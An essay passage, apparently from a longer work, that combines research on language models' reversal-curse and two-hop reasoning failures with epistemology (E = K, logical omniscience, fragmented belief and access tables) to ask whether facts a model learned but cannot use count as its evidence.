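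Balesni and colleagues also tried rewarding the first step directly, by adding a term to the loss that was low when the model's internal state after "Russ's spouse" either resembled Hay or could be used to predict Hay. The model learned to produce such states for the couples in the two-hop training questions, but not for new ones. They note that this term rewarded the model only for finding Hay, not for using Hay to look up the birthplace.

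### The bridge entity as output and as input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from the two roles of the bridge entity. The model learns to produce the name "Hay" from "Russ's spouse is Hay", but learns to recall a birthplace after reading the name from "Hay was born in Showing". A two-hop question needs Hay in both roles, and the internal state that produces the name may be useless for looking up the birthplace. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it. In Wang and Sun's similar explanation of the reversal curse, a model represents the same person differently when reading the name and when producing it.

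Balesni and colleagues offered this only as a hypothesis, but later work supports it. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models on altered facts, for example that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked them to name the head of state of that person's country. The models could state the new facts 97 to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of these two-hop questions correctly. In 25 to 56% of the errors, they gave the bridge entity, "Japan" in this example, as the answer.

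Shi then examined the internal state of Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, at the point where the question describes the country. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Japan", but in most cases that state was still closer to the old country than to the new one.

In the most informative test, Shi left the weights unchanged and replaced this internal state with the one that the original model has when it reads "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Qwen2.5's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose to about 55%, from 21 to 28% depending on the type of fine-tuning. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated country gave at most 20%. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 51% on the same chains with its original facts. So the model could apparently still take the second step, and the problem was the form in which fine-tuning had stored the new fact.

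Zhang and colleagues explain how ordinary training could produce this mismatch. In their eight-layer model, the lower layers had identified the bridge entity by layer 5. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers also find its answer by that point, so the upper layers only need to turn the answer into an output. A two-hop question instead requires the upper layers to look up another fact about the bridge entity. They had been trained to do this only with facts that came second in the two-hop training questions.

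Zhang and colleagues then made the upper and lower halves of the model share their weights, so that the information passed through the same layers twice. The second pass could look up facts using the same weights as the first. Accuracy rose to between 84 and 97% on the combinations where it had been near chance. With facts in natural language, it reached 66 to 79%.

### Whether the model needs practice with the same people

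Some of the newest results suggest that the missing connection never formed. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people and gave each one a friend and an enemy. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of everyone. The training texts also included two-step facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, but only for one group of people.

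Without the two-step texts, the models answered up to 97% of the questions about single facts correctly but almost none of the two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of writing these texts. The best one raised accuracy on two-hop questions to 76% for people in the first group who had not appeared in the fine-tuning questions. For people in the second group, accuracy never rose above 2%.

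Some of the nine methods also made the models forget single facts about the second group, which could explain part of the failure. But in one version of the experiment, a model correctly answered 99% of the questions about single facts and only 1% of the two-hop questions. Even for the first group, accuracy on questions that needed three facts stayed at 1 to 2%.

Additional texts that named the friend did not help on their own, but texts that gave the friend's birthday without naming the friend helped a great deal. The models may therefore have learned a direct link from each person to the birthday of that person's friend. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

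They conclude that a model can combine facts about people only if its training text included combined facts about them. Balesni and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 could sometimes name the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language seems to conflict with this, but the bridge entity there was Scala, which the model had probably met in many chains of facts. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, everyone in the second group had friends and enemies from the same group, so the bridge entities had not appeared in such chains either. Both results fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that practice with the second step matters most.

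The same difference may explain why Shi found the second step intact, since Shi's bridge entities were things the models had already learned a lot about, such as countries. Shi's result therefore applies better to a new brand of a well-known chemical, while Karmim and colleagues' result applies better to a new chemical that few texts mention.

Some kinds of model, however, do not need practice with a particular bridge entity. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed models that run through the same layers twice and pass the bridge entity to the second run as an ordinary input word. They trained these models on facts in an artificial language and tested them with bridge entities that had never appeared in a two-hop training example. When training rewarded only the final answers, two of the three designs got nearly every question right. A standard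 eight-layer model never got more than 1.2% right.

A plain model that ran through its layers twice also failed, although a similar design had worked for Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and Chen's models were trained on only two to four two-hop examples for each single fact, while Zhang and colleagues used about seven, which may explain the different results.

Zhang and Chen also trained their models to predict every word, as real language models do. The best design's accuracy peaked at 78% on average, then fell, ending between 14% and 86% across the six runs. As accuracy fell, the model could still recall both facts but lost some of its ability to take the second step.

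The studies agree that a model can learn both facts without forming a working connection between them, but they differ on how much is missing. In Shi's models, correcting one internal state was enough. In Karmim and colleagues' models, no amount of fine-tuning produced the connection for people outside the first group. The difference probably comes from the models' earlier exposure to the bridge entity, but nobody has varied that exposure while holding everything else constant.

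### Revealing knowledge and creating it

Suppose that after the patient's complaint, the developer trains the model on reversed leaflets, and it now names the chemical correctly whenever someone mentions the brand. This success is no evidence that the old model knew the chemical and only needed help to recall it. The reversed leaflets state the fact in the direction that was missing, so even a model that had never read the original leaflets could have learned it from the reversed ones.

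What a remedy shows about the earlier model depends on whether it changed the weights and whether it supplied the missing information:

| Remedy | Changes the weights | Supplies what was missing | What success shows about the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the model reason first | No | No | It could reach the answer if allowed to reason |
| Inserting the internal state for the bridge entity | No | Yes, the bridge entity | It could take the second step from there |
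| Training on reversed text | Yes | Yes, the reverse direction | Nothing about the reverse direction |
| Training on Identity Bridge sentences | Yes | No | It had learned facts from which training could build the reverse |

Reasoning is the clearest way to reveal what a model knows, because the weights stay the same and nobody gives the model a hint. But it may reveal less than it seems to. If a model finds the chemical sold under a brand name by listing candidates and recalling the brand name of each, it has shown only that it can recall brands from chemicals, and it may not have stored the link from the brand to the chemical.

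Shi's replacement of an internal state also leaves the weights unchanged, but the researcher has to know the right bridge entity and insert it. This is a little like telling the model which chemical the brand contains before asking about the danger. If the model then answers correctly, it had learned about the danger and could use that fact, but it might not have identified the chemical without help.

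The Identity Bridge is a more difficult case. The sentences in its additional training don't say who is married to whom, so the model must have got this information from the sentences about husbands. The earlier model therefore had enough information for that training to build the reverse fact, but it did not yet have the fact in a form it could use. In the one-layer model, the weights from husbands to wives were all zero before the additional training, and no prompt could have made the model prefer the right wife.

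A developer can learn more from retraining by leaving out the fact in question. For example, they could train the model to connect other brands with the dangers of their chemicals, then test it on the patient's medicine. If it succeeds, the earlier model must have learned the relevant facts, because the training didn't cover that medicine. But it may not have been able to connect them until the training added that ability. Failure wouldn't show that the facts were missing, since Karmim and colleagues' models had learned nearly all the single facts about people for whom such training did not help.

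The test also has to use the version of the model that advised the patient. Zhang and Chen's models gained and then lost the ability to combine facts during a single training run, while still recalling each fact separately. A later version may therefore answer correctly when the earlier one could not, or the other way round. A developer needs to keep a copy of the weights from the time of the advice to be able to test what the model could do then.

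## Reasons for counting everything the model learned as its evidence

Suppose tests show that the model had learned about the medicine's danger but could not use that information. Whether the danger was part of its evidence depends on what it takes to have evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* describes three possible answers. A person's evidence might be everything in her memory, only what she is conscious of at the moment, or whatever she could easily bring to mind by reflecting.

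The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who believes, with good reason, that most television newscasters are reliable. Fifteen years ago he heard from a trustworthy source that one of them, Mick Stuppagin, nearly always gets the news wrong. He still has the memory but can't recall it, and when someone asks about Mick, he says Mick is reliable. If everything in his memory counts as evidence, his belief is unjustified, even if he reflected carefully and is blameless.

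Some people find this verdict hard to accept, but it is also hard to accept that only conscious thoughts count as evidence. Most of us are justified in believing that George Washington was the first US president as soon as we think of it, without consciously recalling anything that supports it. So at least some of what we remember unconsciously seems to count. Three arguments support counting all of it and, if they apply to language models, counting everything a model learned.

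### The same information in a different order

In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed people by number instead of by name. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, point out that such a book contained exactly the same information as an ordinary one, but in a different order. A hacker could use it to look up immediately who had a particular number, whereas with an ordinary phone book he might have had to read hundreds of pages.

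A similar argument applies to "A is B" and "B is A". It relies on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view of belief, which Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, explain and criticise. On this view, the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Believing that Alice is married to Bob means taking the real world to be one of those in which they are married. The argument then runs:

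1. The information in a sentence is the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is true.
2. "Alice is married to Bob" and "Bob is married to Alice" are true in exactly the same worlds.
3. So the sentences contain the same information, and anyone who has the information in one has the information in the other.
4. A model that learned the first sentence has the information in it.
5. So the model has the information that Bob is married to Alice, even if it can't name Bob's wife.

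Premise 2 is hard to deny, as long as the second sentence is a proper inverse of the first. Premise 1 is more controversial. Stalnaker supports it by treating beliefs as a little like thermometer readings. On his account, someone believes a claim if she is in a state that, under ideal conditions, she would be in only if the claim were true and because it was true. Any state that tracks Alice's marriage to Bob in this way also tracks Bob's marriage to Alice, because one cannot exist without the other.

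One strange consequence of this view is that everyone would already believe Fermat's Last Theorem, because mathematical truths hold in every possible world. Stalnaker replies that people who seem not to know a theorem are really ignorant of what the sentence stating it expresses. He also thinks a mind can consist of several fragments, each with its own consistent beliefs. In Bjerring and Tang's example, someone knows in one fragment that it is raining, and in another that rain will cancel AC Milan's game. If she never puts the two together, she doesn't know that the game is off.

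The argument therefore applies to the reversal curse but not to two-hop failures. On Stalnaker's view, "Alice is married to Bob" and "Bob is married to Alice" express the same proposition, so any fragment that contains Alice's marriage to Bob also contains Bob's marriage to Alice. But "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" express different propositions, which could be in different fragments. A model could have both without having the information that Russ's spouse was born in Showing.

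Even for the reversal curse, premise 4 is doubtful. The model may have learned a one-way association from "Alice" to "Bob" instead of a proposition about a marriage. A child could learn to say "Bob" whenever she hears a certain phrase in a language she doesn't speak. She would have learned a link between sounds, and it would be odd to say she had information about who is married to whom.

Someone defending the argument could reply that the form of the information doesn't matter. The model's weights changed because a text reported the marriage, and the text reported it because Alice and Bob had married. But a phone book contains information in this sense too, and nobody thinks it has beliefs. Bjerring and Tang note that for Stalnaker, a state must also be closely connected with desires and actions to count as a belief.

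If the model can only complete the training sentence, it has shown little more than the child has. Premise 4 is more plausible if the model can also answer questions in new words, apply the fact in unfamiliar tasks and reject claims that conflict with it. But even such a model may have learned something narrower than a proposition, because there is evidence that models store each direction of a fact separately.

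The phone book comparison also fits some models better than others. Someone with a phone book can find out who has a number by reading every listing. A model that can reason before answering can do something similar by listing candidates and recalling the facts about each one. A one-layer model with no weight from Bob to Alice can't search this way, so the comparison fits it less well.

### "I knew that already"

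Another argument starts from what it is like to hear the answer to a puzzle. Elga and Rayo base their version on an example that the philosopher Lawrence Powers published in 1978. Suppose someone who is stuck on the crossword clue hears that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "MT". She might well think, "I knew that already." The argument is:

1. If a statement tells someone nothing new, she already had the information in it.
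2. Hearing that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "MT" tells her nothing new.
3. So she had this information while she was stuck.

Elga and Rayo also describe a case that closely resembles the reversal curse. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he scratches his head and mutters that he knows this. Hearing her name would probably feel like a reminder.

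That feeling is weak evidence, because people tend to overestimate how much they knew once they have heard the answer, which psychologists call hindsight bias. People can also easily confuse knowing something with being able to check it quickly. Most people can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 with a little arithmetic, but few would say they already knew it. The crossword solver may likewise be checking the answer by spelling the word. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that some people will think she learns something new, but they doubt it.

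The reply "I knew that already" from a model is even weaker evidence, because the model may be imitating what people write or just agreeing with the user. To pass a serious version of the test, it would have to respond differently to true and false reminders. For example, a tester could name a chemical and ask whether the patient's brand contains it, using the right chemical in some conversations and plausible wrong ones in others. A model that already had the information should accept the right chemical much more often than the wrong ones.

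A model could pass this test using only what it learned in the original direction. It could start from the chemical in the question, recall its brand name and check whether it matches, much as models seem to do with multiple-choice questions. The crossword solver does something similar when she goes from "dreamt" to its spelling, so anyone who thinks she had the information all along has some reason to say the same about the model. A sceptic could say that both had only a fact that let them check the answer.

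The result for two-hop questions depends on whether the model can reason first. Suppose a tester tells one of Balesni and colleagues' models that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. The model will probably fail to confirm this if it has to respond immediately, because these models did no better than chance when they had to name the city themselves. With a chain of thought, it would probably recall both facts and confirm the claim. Even the crossword solver might need a second or two, so the tester has to decide in advance how much reasoning a model can do and still count as already knowing something.

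A developer could also test this by fine-tuning a model on the reverse of some facts it has already learned, and on similar facts about unfamiliar people. If it learned the reversed facts faster, the earlier training must have left something useful behind. Imran and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o learned a behaviour faster when it had already read a description of it. But something that speeds up later training isn't necessarily information that the model had when it advised the patient.

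### Judging by total evidence

The third argument relies on the principle that we should take all our evidence into account. As Neta (2008) puts it in *What Evidence Do You Have?*, our confidence in a hypothesis should be proportional to how well our total evidence supports it.

Williamson's *E = K, but what about R?* gives an example that shows why this matters. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, and a completely reliable device reports that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. Of the 26 remaining possibilities, 25 are odd, so the probability that the number is odd is 25/26, or about 96%. If the device had instead reported that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50, the probability would again be 25/26. But if it gives both reports, the number must be 50, and the probability that it is odd is zero.

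Two facts about a medicine can also together support a conclusion that neither supports alone. For example, someone who knows that a brand contains a certain chemical and that the chemical is dangerous has a reason to avoid the brand, but knowing only one of these facts would not give them that reason.

In his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson proposed that a person's total evidence is everything she knows. He abbreviates this as E = K. Applied to the medical case, the argument is:

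1. An agent's evidence is everything it knows.
2. The model knew which chemical the brand contains, and that this chemical is dangerous for people with the patient's condition.
3. So both facts were part of its evidence.
4. A choice is reasonable only if the agent's total evidence supports it.
5. The model's total evidence counted strongly against recommending the medicine, so the recommendation was unreasonable.

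Williamson supports premise 1 by looking at how we use evidence. We rule out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, look for the hypothesis that best explains it, and work out how probable a hypothesis is given it. He argues that evidence must be true to serve these purposes, since false evidence could rule out a true hypothesis. The person must also have access to the evidence, which Williamson takes to mean that she knows it. *Evidence and Inference* also concludes that evidence is knowledge, starting from the idea that evidence is what lets us extend our knowledge by inference.

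Zardini (2017) disagrees with Williamson, arguing in *K ⊈ E* that we can know something without it being part of our evidence. *Evidence and Knowledge* (2011) defends a slightly revised version of Williamson's view, on which everything we know without inferring it is evidence. A warning that a model read in a leaflet would probably count as evidence on this version, but it is less clear whether the identity of "City 50337" would, since GPT-3.5 had to work it out from thousands of distances.

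Premise 2 assumes that models can know things, which most of the philosophers in Fierro and colleagues' survey denied. If they are right and evidence is knowledge, then models have no evidence at all. We could save the argument by counting as evidence any fact that a model reliably recalls, but then we would need a new defence of premise 1.

If we allow that models know things, the argument works well for two-hop failures. Balesni and colleagues' models could state almost without error who Russ's spouse was and where Hay was born, but they failed to draw the conclusion from these two facts. It is hard to see what more they would have to do to have the facts.

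The argument works less well for the reversal curse. E = K implies that if the model knows that the brand contains the chemical, this fact is part of its evidence. But if the model can only go from the chemical to the brand, it is unclear whether it knows this. To show that it does, we would have to return to the argument that both directions are the same information, which has its own problems.

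### Having evidence and responding to it

If a model has both facts but doesn't combine them, it may have good evidence and respond to it poorly. Philosophers make a similar distinction between being justified in believing something and believing it for good reasons. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone can have good evidence for a claim and still believe it only because of wishful thinking, or never consider it at all. The model had good reason to conclude that the medicine was dangerous, whether or not it did so.

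If Williamson is right about evidence, the model could have had this evidence without being able to tell that it did. He thinks that people often can't tell what their evidence is. For example, a zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra thinks he knows he saw a zebra, so he is wrong about what his evidence includes. Williamson argues that a fact can also be part of someone's evidence when she is in no position to know that it is.

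*Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (Smithies 2015) discusses an example by the philosopher David Christensen that shows why the distinction matters. Kelly has noticed a grizzly cub close by and knows that being close to one is dangerous, but she doesn't put the two facts together and so doesn't realise she is in danger. Cherry also knows that being close to a grizzly cub is dangerous, but she has no idea that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly.

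A model that knows both facts about the medicine but doesn't combine them is like Kelly, and one that never learned what the brand contains is like Cherry. The two models may give the patient the same advice, but if everything a model learned counts as evidence, only the first model's advice is unreasonable. This may seem unfair, since the first model does no more harm than the second and may be just as unable to give the warning.

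### The case for an ideal standard

Smithies defends a very demanding standard, on which an ideally rational person would be certain of every logical truth. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. It follows from the usual rules of probability, which also imply that

if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)

where P(A) is the probability that someone gives to A. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to the claim that the brand contains the chemical and the chemical is dangerous for the patient. It must then give at least 90% to the claim that the brand is dangerous for the patient, because the second claim follows from the first.

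The philosopher Richard Foley objected that knowing all the facts would be just as ideal as knowing all the logic, yet nobody thinks rationality requires knowing all the facts. Christensen replies that much bad thinking involves ignoring logical relationships, as when someone is more confident in "A and B" than in A. If we removed all such mistakes, we would end up with logical omniscience, without having to learn any new facts about the world.

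Smithies adds a thought experiment about a demon that deceives people. Someone to whom it gives false experiences of her surroundings can still respond to them rationally, but if it makes contradictions seem true to her, it has damaged her rationality. The intuition is fairly strong for obvious contradictions, but much weaker for complicated theorems, which nobody expects people to recognize as true.

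According to *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, many philosophers who work with probabilities think ideally rational people must be logically omniscient. One popular argument for this is that people who break the rules of probability have less accurate beliefs than people who follow them.

### The demand for every consequence

The main objection to this standard is that it is far too demanding for a language model. A model that had learned only a million facts could pair them in about 500 billion ways, and many conclusions need more than two facts. If its evidence includes everything it learned, an ideal response would take into account every consequence of its whole training corpus, which no person or computer could do.

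Training texts also contradict each other, and in standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If every claim in those texts counted as evidence, the model's evidence would support both recommending the medicine and not recommending it. Williamson's view avoids this because only truths can be known, and truths never contradict each other. Someone who wants to count everything a model learned should therefore count only the truths it learned.

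It is tempting to require only the obvious consequences, but Elga and Rayo show that this is difficult. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If someone's confidence has to respect each step, then

P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ)

and so she must be at least as confident in Aₙ as in A₁. But a long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps and still reach a conclusion that nobody would have guessed. As long as one set of probabilities represents everything a person believes, requiring the easy inferences also means requiring many hard ones.

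The standard reply is that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. No one plays perfect chess, but we can still judge a move by comparing it with the best one. Smithies also points out that some people with delusions cannot stop believing that an impostor has replaced their spouse, yet we still call the belief irrational. He quotes Christensen's remark that in epistemology, the study of knowledge, "we need not grade on effort". On this view, saying that the model ought to have recognised the danger means that an ideal response to its evidence would have included recognising it. It doesn't imply that the model could have done so or that it deserves blame.

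This reply needs a way to measure how far a choice falls short of the ideal. Smithies measures it by the quality of the reasoning, and uses an example to show why comparing probabilities doesn't work. Someone gets a list of 50 logical truths and 50 logical falsehoods, all so complicated that she can only guess which is which. The ideal probabilities are 100% for the truths and 0% for the falsehoods, but the reasonable response for her is to give each one 50%. If she guessed and happened to get them all right, her probabilities would match the ideal ones, but her reasoning would be terrible.

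A model that warns every patient with kidney disease about every medicine gives the ideal warning in this case, but not because of anything it knows about the medicine. A model that recalls both facts but combines them incorrectly is closer to ideal reasoning, even if its advice is worse.

The size of the training corpus is also less of a problem if we judge one choice at a time. We can see that the model missed this consequence without working out all the consequences of everything it learned. It needed only two facts and one short step, so we can describe precisely how it fell short of the ideal.

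But an ideal standard can be a poor guide for an agent that can't meet it. Smithies borrows an example from the philosopher Gary Watson, in which a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally, the player would shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that he might hit his opponent with his racquet, so the most reasonable thing he can do is leave the court immediately. This judgment relies on what Smithies calls an ordinary standard of rationality, under which the rational option is the best of those the agent can take on the basis of good enough reasoning.

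By this ordinary standard, a model that often misses dangers when it has to answer immediately might do best to send the patient to a pharmacist, even if an ideal reasoner with the same evidence could have warned the patient. Smithies connects praise and blame with the ordinary standard, so even a defender of the ideal standard can agree that a model's abilities matter when we decide whether to blame it. Williamson, whose theory counts everything a person knows as evidence, also warns that the study of knowledge becomes uninteresting if it ignores too many of real thinkers' limitations.

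## Reasons for counting only what the model can reach

The comparison with a phone book can also support the opposite conclusion. A hacker who had a number and wanted a name cared only about the reverse book, although it contained the same information as the ordinary one. We can't judge what it would have been reasonable for him to do in the next minute without knowing which book he had.

Memory works in a similar way. Jack can recall the apartment number, 23-H, when given the name "Beatrice Ogden", but he can't recall the name when given the number. As Elga and Rayo point out, he could direct a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door. It would be harsh to call him unreasonable for just saying "hello", even though her name is somewhere in his memory.

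They also describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat face with no beard. A second witness does the opposite. Both remember a bearded face and a beardless one, so a list of everything they remember would not distinguish them. To predict or judge what either witness does, we have to say which remembered face the witness uses for which task.

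On this view, a model's evidence for a choice is the information it can use when making that choice. A warning it can recite in a test doesn't count if it can't use the warning when a patient asks for advice.

### Access tables and the choice rule

Elga and Rayo describe what an agent can use with an access table. Each row gives a choice condition, which is a type of situation in which the agent must answer or act, and the information available in that condition. Part of Jack's table looks like this:

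| Choice condition | Accessible information |
|---|---|
| Given a name, asked for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Given an apartment, asked for the name | Nothing relevant |

In a fuller version, each condition c has its own set of probabilities, P_c. Elga and Rayo use them to state what they call the fragmented choice rule:

in condition c, choose the option with the highest expected value according to P_c

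The ordinary rule of maximising expected value is a special case of this rule, for an agent that can use all its information in every condition and so needs only one row in its table. The agent doesn't have to know its table or do any calculations, because the table is an observer's description of the agent.

Elga and Rayo credit the underlying idea to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. In a 1982 paper, Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, Stalnaker added that we can judge an action by the fragment that guides it. All of a person's actions may then be rational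 even if no single picture of the world guides them all.

Egan argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that a single, inconsistent set of beliefs doesn't fit how people like Lewis behave. Lewis acts as if he had one sensible map when he is on the street and a different sensible map when he is by the tracks, rather than as if Princeton had an impossible geography.

Accepting access tables doesn't require accepting the choice rule. Elga and Rayo treat belief as a feature of the whole table. They would say Jack believes something if his table predicts enough of the behaviour we expect from someone who believes it. So Jack may believe, and even know, that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H while he stands at her door unable to recall her name. If evidence is everything a person knows, as Williamson holds, her name is part of Jack's evidence even then. But under the fragmented choice rule, her name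 has no bearing on what he should do there.

The main reason to prefer the choice rule is that an agent can follow its advice. Jack can't follow the advice "use her name", just as Jackson's doctor can't follow the advice "prescribe the cure". An ideal standard may still measure how good a choice was, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have chosen better with what it had.

### An access table for GPT-3

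Elga and Rayo do not discuss language models, and Berglund and colleagues do not use access tables. But we can put the results for the largest GPT-3 model, which Berglund and colleagues trained on facts about invented people in one order, into a table of this kind:

| Choice condition | Facts learned name first | Facts learned description first |
|---|---|---|
| Name given, description wanted | The description (50.0%) | Nothing relevant (0.1%) |
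| Description given, name wanted | Nothing relevant (0.0%) | The name (96.7%) |
| Sentence in the prompt, reverse wanted | The name (100%) | The description (100%) |

Suppose someone asks this model who directed "A Journey Through Time". Its training data includes 30 sentences naming Daphne Barrington as the director, but in this condition the model gives her name no higher probability than a random name. If a wrong answer does any harm, the model should answer "I don't know" under the choice rule. Naming her would be a lucky guess, like Jill prescribing drug B when B happens to be the cure.

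In the bottom row, a single sentence in the prompt gives the model access to a name that 30 training sentences did not. So if a clinic's software adds a drug's chemical name to the prompt, it changes what the model can reasonably recommend, even though its weights stay the same.

These percentages are shares of correct answers, averaged over 30 people and several wordings, not the probabilities that the choice rule needs. The bottom row comes from a separate test with three worked examples in the prompt. A score of 50% could mean that the model can describe half the people with any wording, or that it can describe all of them but only with some wordings. In the first case, the model has access to only some of the facts. In the second, its access to each fact depends on the wording, so the table needs separate rows for different wordings.

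### Choosing without having worked everything out

The choice rule also explains why Dr Watson may look at the note with the solution to Moriarty's logic puzzle. Standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, which implies that Watson is already certain of the solution and has no reason to look. In an access table, the row for Watson's present condition can leave out the solution, which makes the note worth reading.

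If we kept one set of probabilities and dropped the axioms that cause the trouble, someone could give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same thing. Elga and Rayo give the example of a person who has to press a piano key with her left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same option, but the calculation might give them different expected values, and the theory would need a rule for which one counts.

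Elga and Rayo avoid this by keeping each row coherent and spreading logical information over the table. An agent who understands "and" should see that "it is sunny and windy" implies "it is sunny" when it attends to both sentences, but it need not see this in every other condition. The logician Gottlob Frege understood his axioms and could draw obvious conclusions from them, but he did not see that they led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. In Elga and Rayo's terms, each obvious step was in some row of Frege's table, but no row contained them all.

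They illustrate how thinking changes a table with another of Moriarty's tricks. An associate of his offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

If Watson gives the sentence a probability p, the bet has an expected value of 100p − 5 pounds, which is positive whenever p is above 5%. The sentence looks as if it might be true, so a snap decision would favour the bet. But Watson can also go through it piece by piece. The part before the middle "and" is true only if it is sunny, and the rest is true only if it is windy and not sunny. The sentence is therefore a contradiction, so Watson declines the bet.

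When Watson hears the offer, he can thus accept, refuse or think. The choice rule applies to thinking too, so he should think if that has the highest expected value according to the probabilities he has before he starts. This threatens a regress, since deciding whether to think also takes thought. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the problem and leave it for further work.

In Elga and Rayo's simple model, whatever Watson works out becomes available in every row of his table. Egan (2021) objects in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”* that this requires too much, since Watson needs the insight only in the condition he is in. Language models support Egan's objection. When a model works something out in a chain of thought, its weights ordinarily stay the same, so it begins the next conversation with the same table.

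### Limited memories

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argued that minds like ours need to be organised so that only some of what they store is accessible at any time. If so, judging an agent only by what it can access does not excuse bad organisation. As Elga and Rayo summarise the argument, we constantly have to quickly find memories that bear on our situation, so we need a small short-term store that we can quickly search and check for contradictions. The rules of thumb that guide these searches make different information available in different circumstances.

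If this is right, limited access is partly a trade-off for being able to act in time. In Egan's example, a person driving through Baltimore doesn't need everything she knows about the streets of New Brunswick. Her memory works well if she recalls each city's streets when she is there.

Language models also can't work out, before each reply, everything that follows from what they have stored, but the argument doesn't apply to them exactly. A model runs each token through its layers instead of looking through its memories one at a time, and the number of layers limits how many steps it can take before it answers.

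In "Having Evidence" (1988), the philosopher Richard Feldman defended a much narrower view, that a person's evidence includes only what she is thinking of at the time. This view excuses the man who can't recall the warning about Mick Stuppagin, but it doesn't easily account for beliefs like the one about George Washington, which seem justified before we think of any support for them.

Feldman's standard would be very strict for language models. The text in a model's prompt and chain of thought is probably the nearest thing it has to a thought before the mind. If only that text counted, a model that immediately answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France would have no evidence for its answer.

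Elga and Rayo's standard is broader. Information can be accessible to an agent that has never put it into words, as long as the agent can use it immediately when needed. They borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh, who points out that some people who order a book care only that it ships quickly, not whether it was waiting in a warehouse or printed after they ordered. Likewise, we don't need to know how a model's weights hold a warning to ask whether the model could use it.

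### Beliefs that depend on the question

Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek have developed a related view, on which people hold beliefs relative to questions. They treat a question as a way of dividing up the possible worlds. "Who is Alice's husband?" groups the worlds by whom Alice is married to, while "Who is Bob's wife?" groups them by whom Bob is married to. The worlds where Alice and Bob are married to each other form a group under both questions. On this view, a model can have the information relative to one question but not the other, even though the answers describe the same fact.

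This fits the reversal curse well, and also the difference between recognising and recalling an answer. Egan imagines Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether the name is Gretl. Both answers need the same information, but the two questions divide the possibilities differently.

What an agent can use sometimes depends on more than the question. Elga and Rayo cite a patient who cannot state the angle of a slot or show it by turning a card in her hand, but who turns the card correctly at once when she has to put it through the slot. Language models' performance can also vary while the question stays the same. Gemini 3 Pro did better on two-hop questions when filler numbers followed them, and with a chain of thought GPT-4o could answer many questions that it could not answer immediately. An access table can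 give each of these conditions its own row, while a theory based only on the question needs an addition to distinguish them.

### How finely to divide the conditions

The freedom to add rows creates a problem. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that theories of this kind don't explain anything. His example is Magellan, who has inconsistent beliefs about the streets of his town and gives different directions on different occasions. A defender of fragments might say that Magellan acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. But the only meaning Norby can find for "active" is that the fragment is guiding behaviour, so the explanation just says that Magellan acts on a belief when he acts on it.

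Norby's complaint is about explanation, but it leads to a worse problem for judging choices. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous medicine to a patient whose message contains a spelling mistake. We could add a row for that exact message and fill it with probabilities that make the medicine look like the best option. The recommendation would then be reasonable under the choice rule. We could do the same for any recommendation, so no choice could be bad.

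Elga and Rayo reply that the conditions in a good table must be fine enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but still coarse enough to describe them systematically. They don't require the rows to match parts of the brain. In their analogy, drinkers of many alien species in a cantina might share a piece of information although their minds work in completely different ways.

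This reply rules out a row for every spelling mistake, but it doesn't settle exactly which rows to allow. It also refers to the agent's rational dispositions, which is awkward if we want to use the table to find out which choices are rational. Egan, who favours fragmented models, calls the need for further limits an urgent open question. He thinks there should be some behaviour that we would refuse to explain by beliefs.

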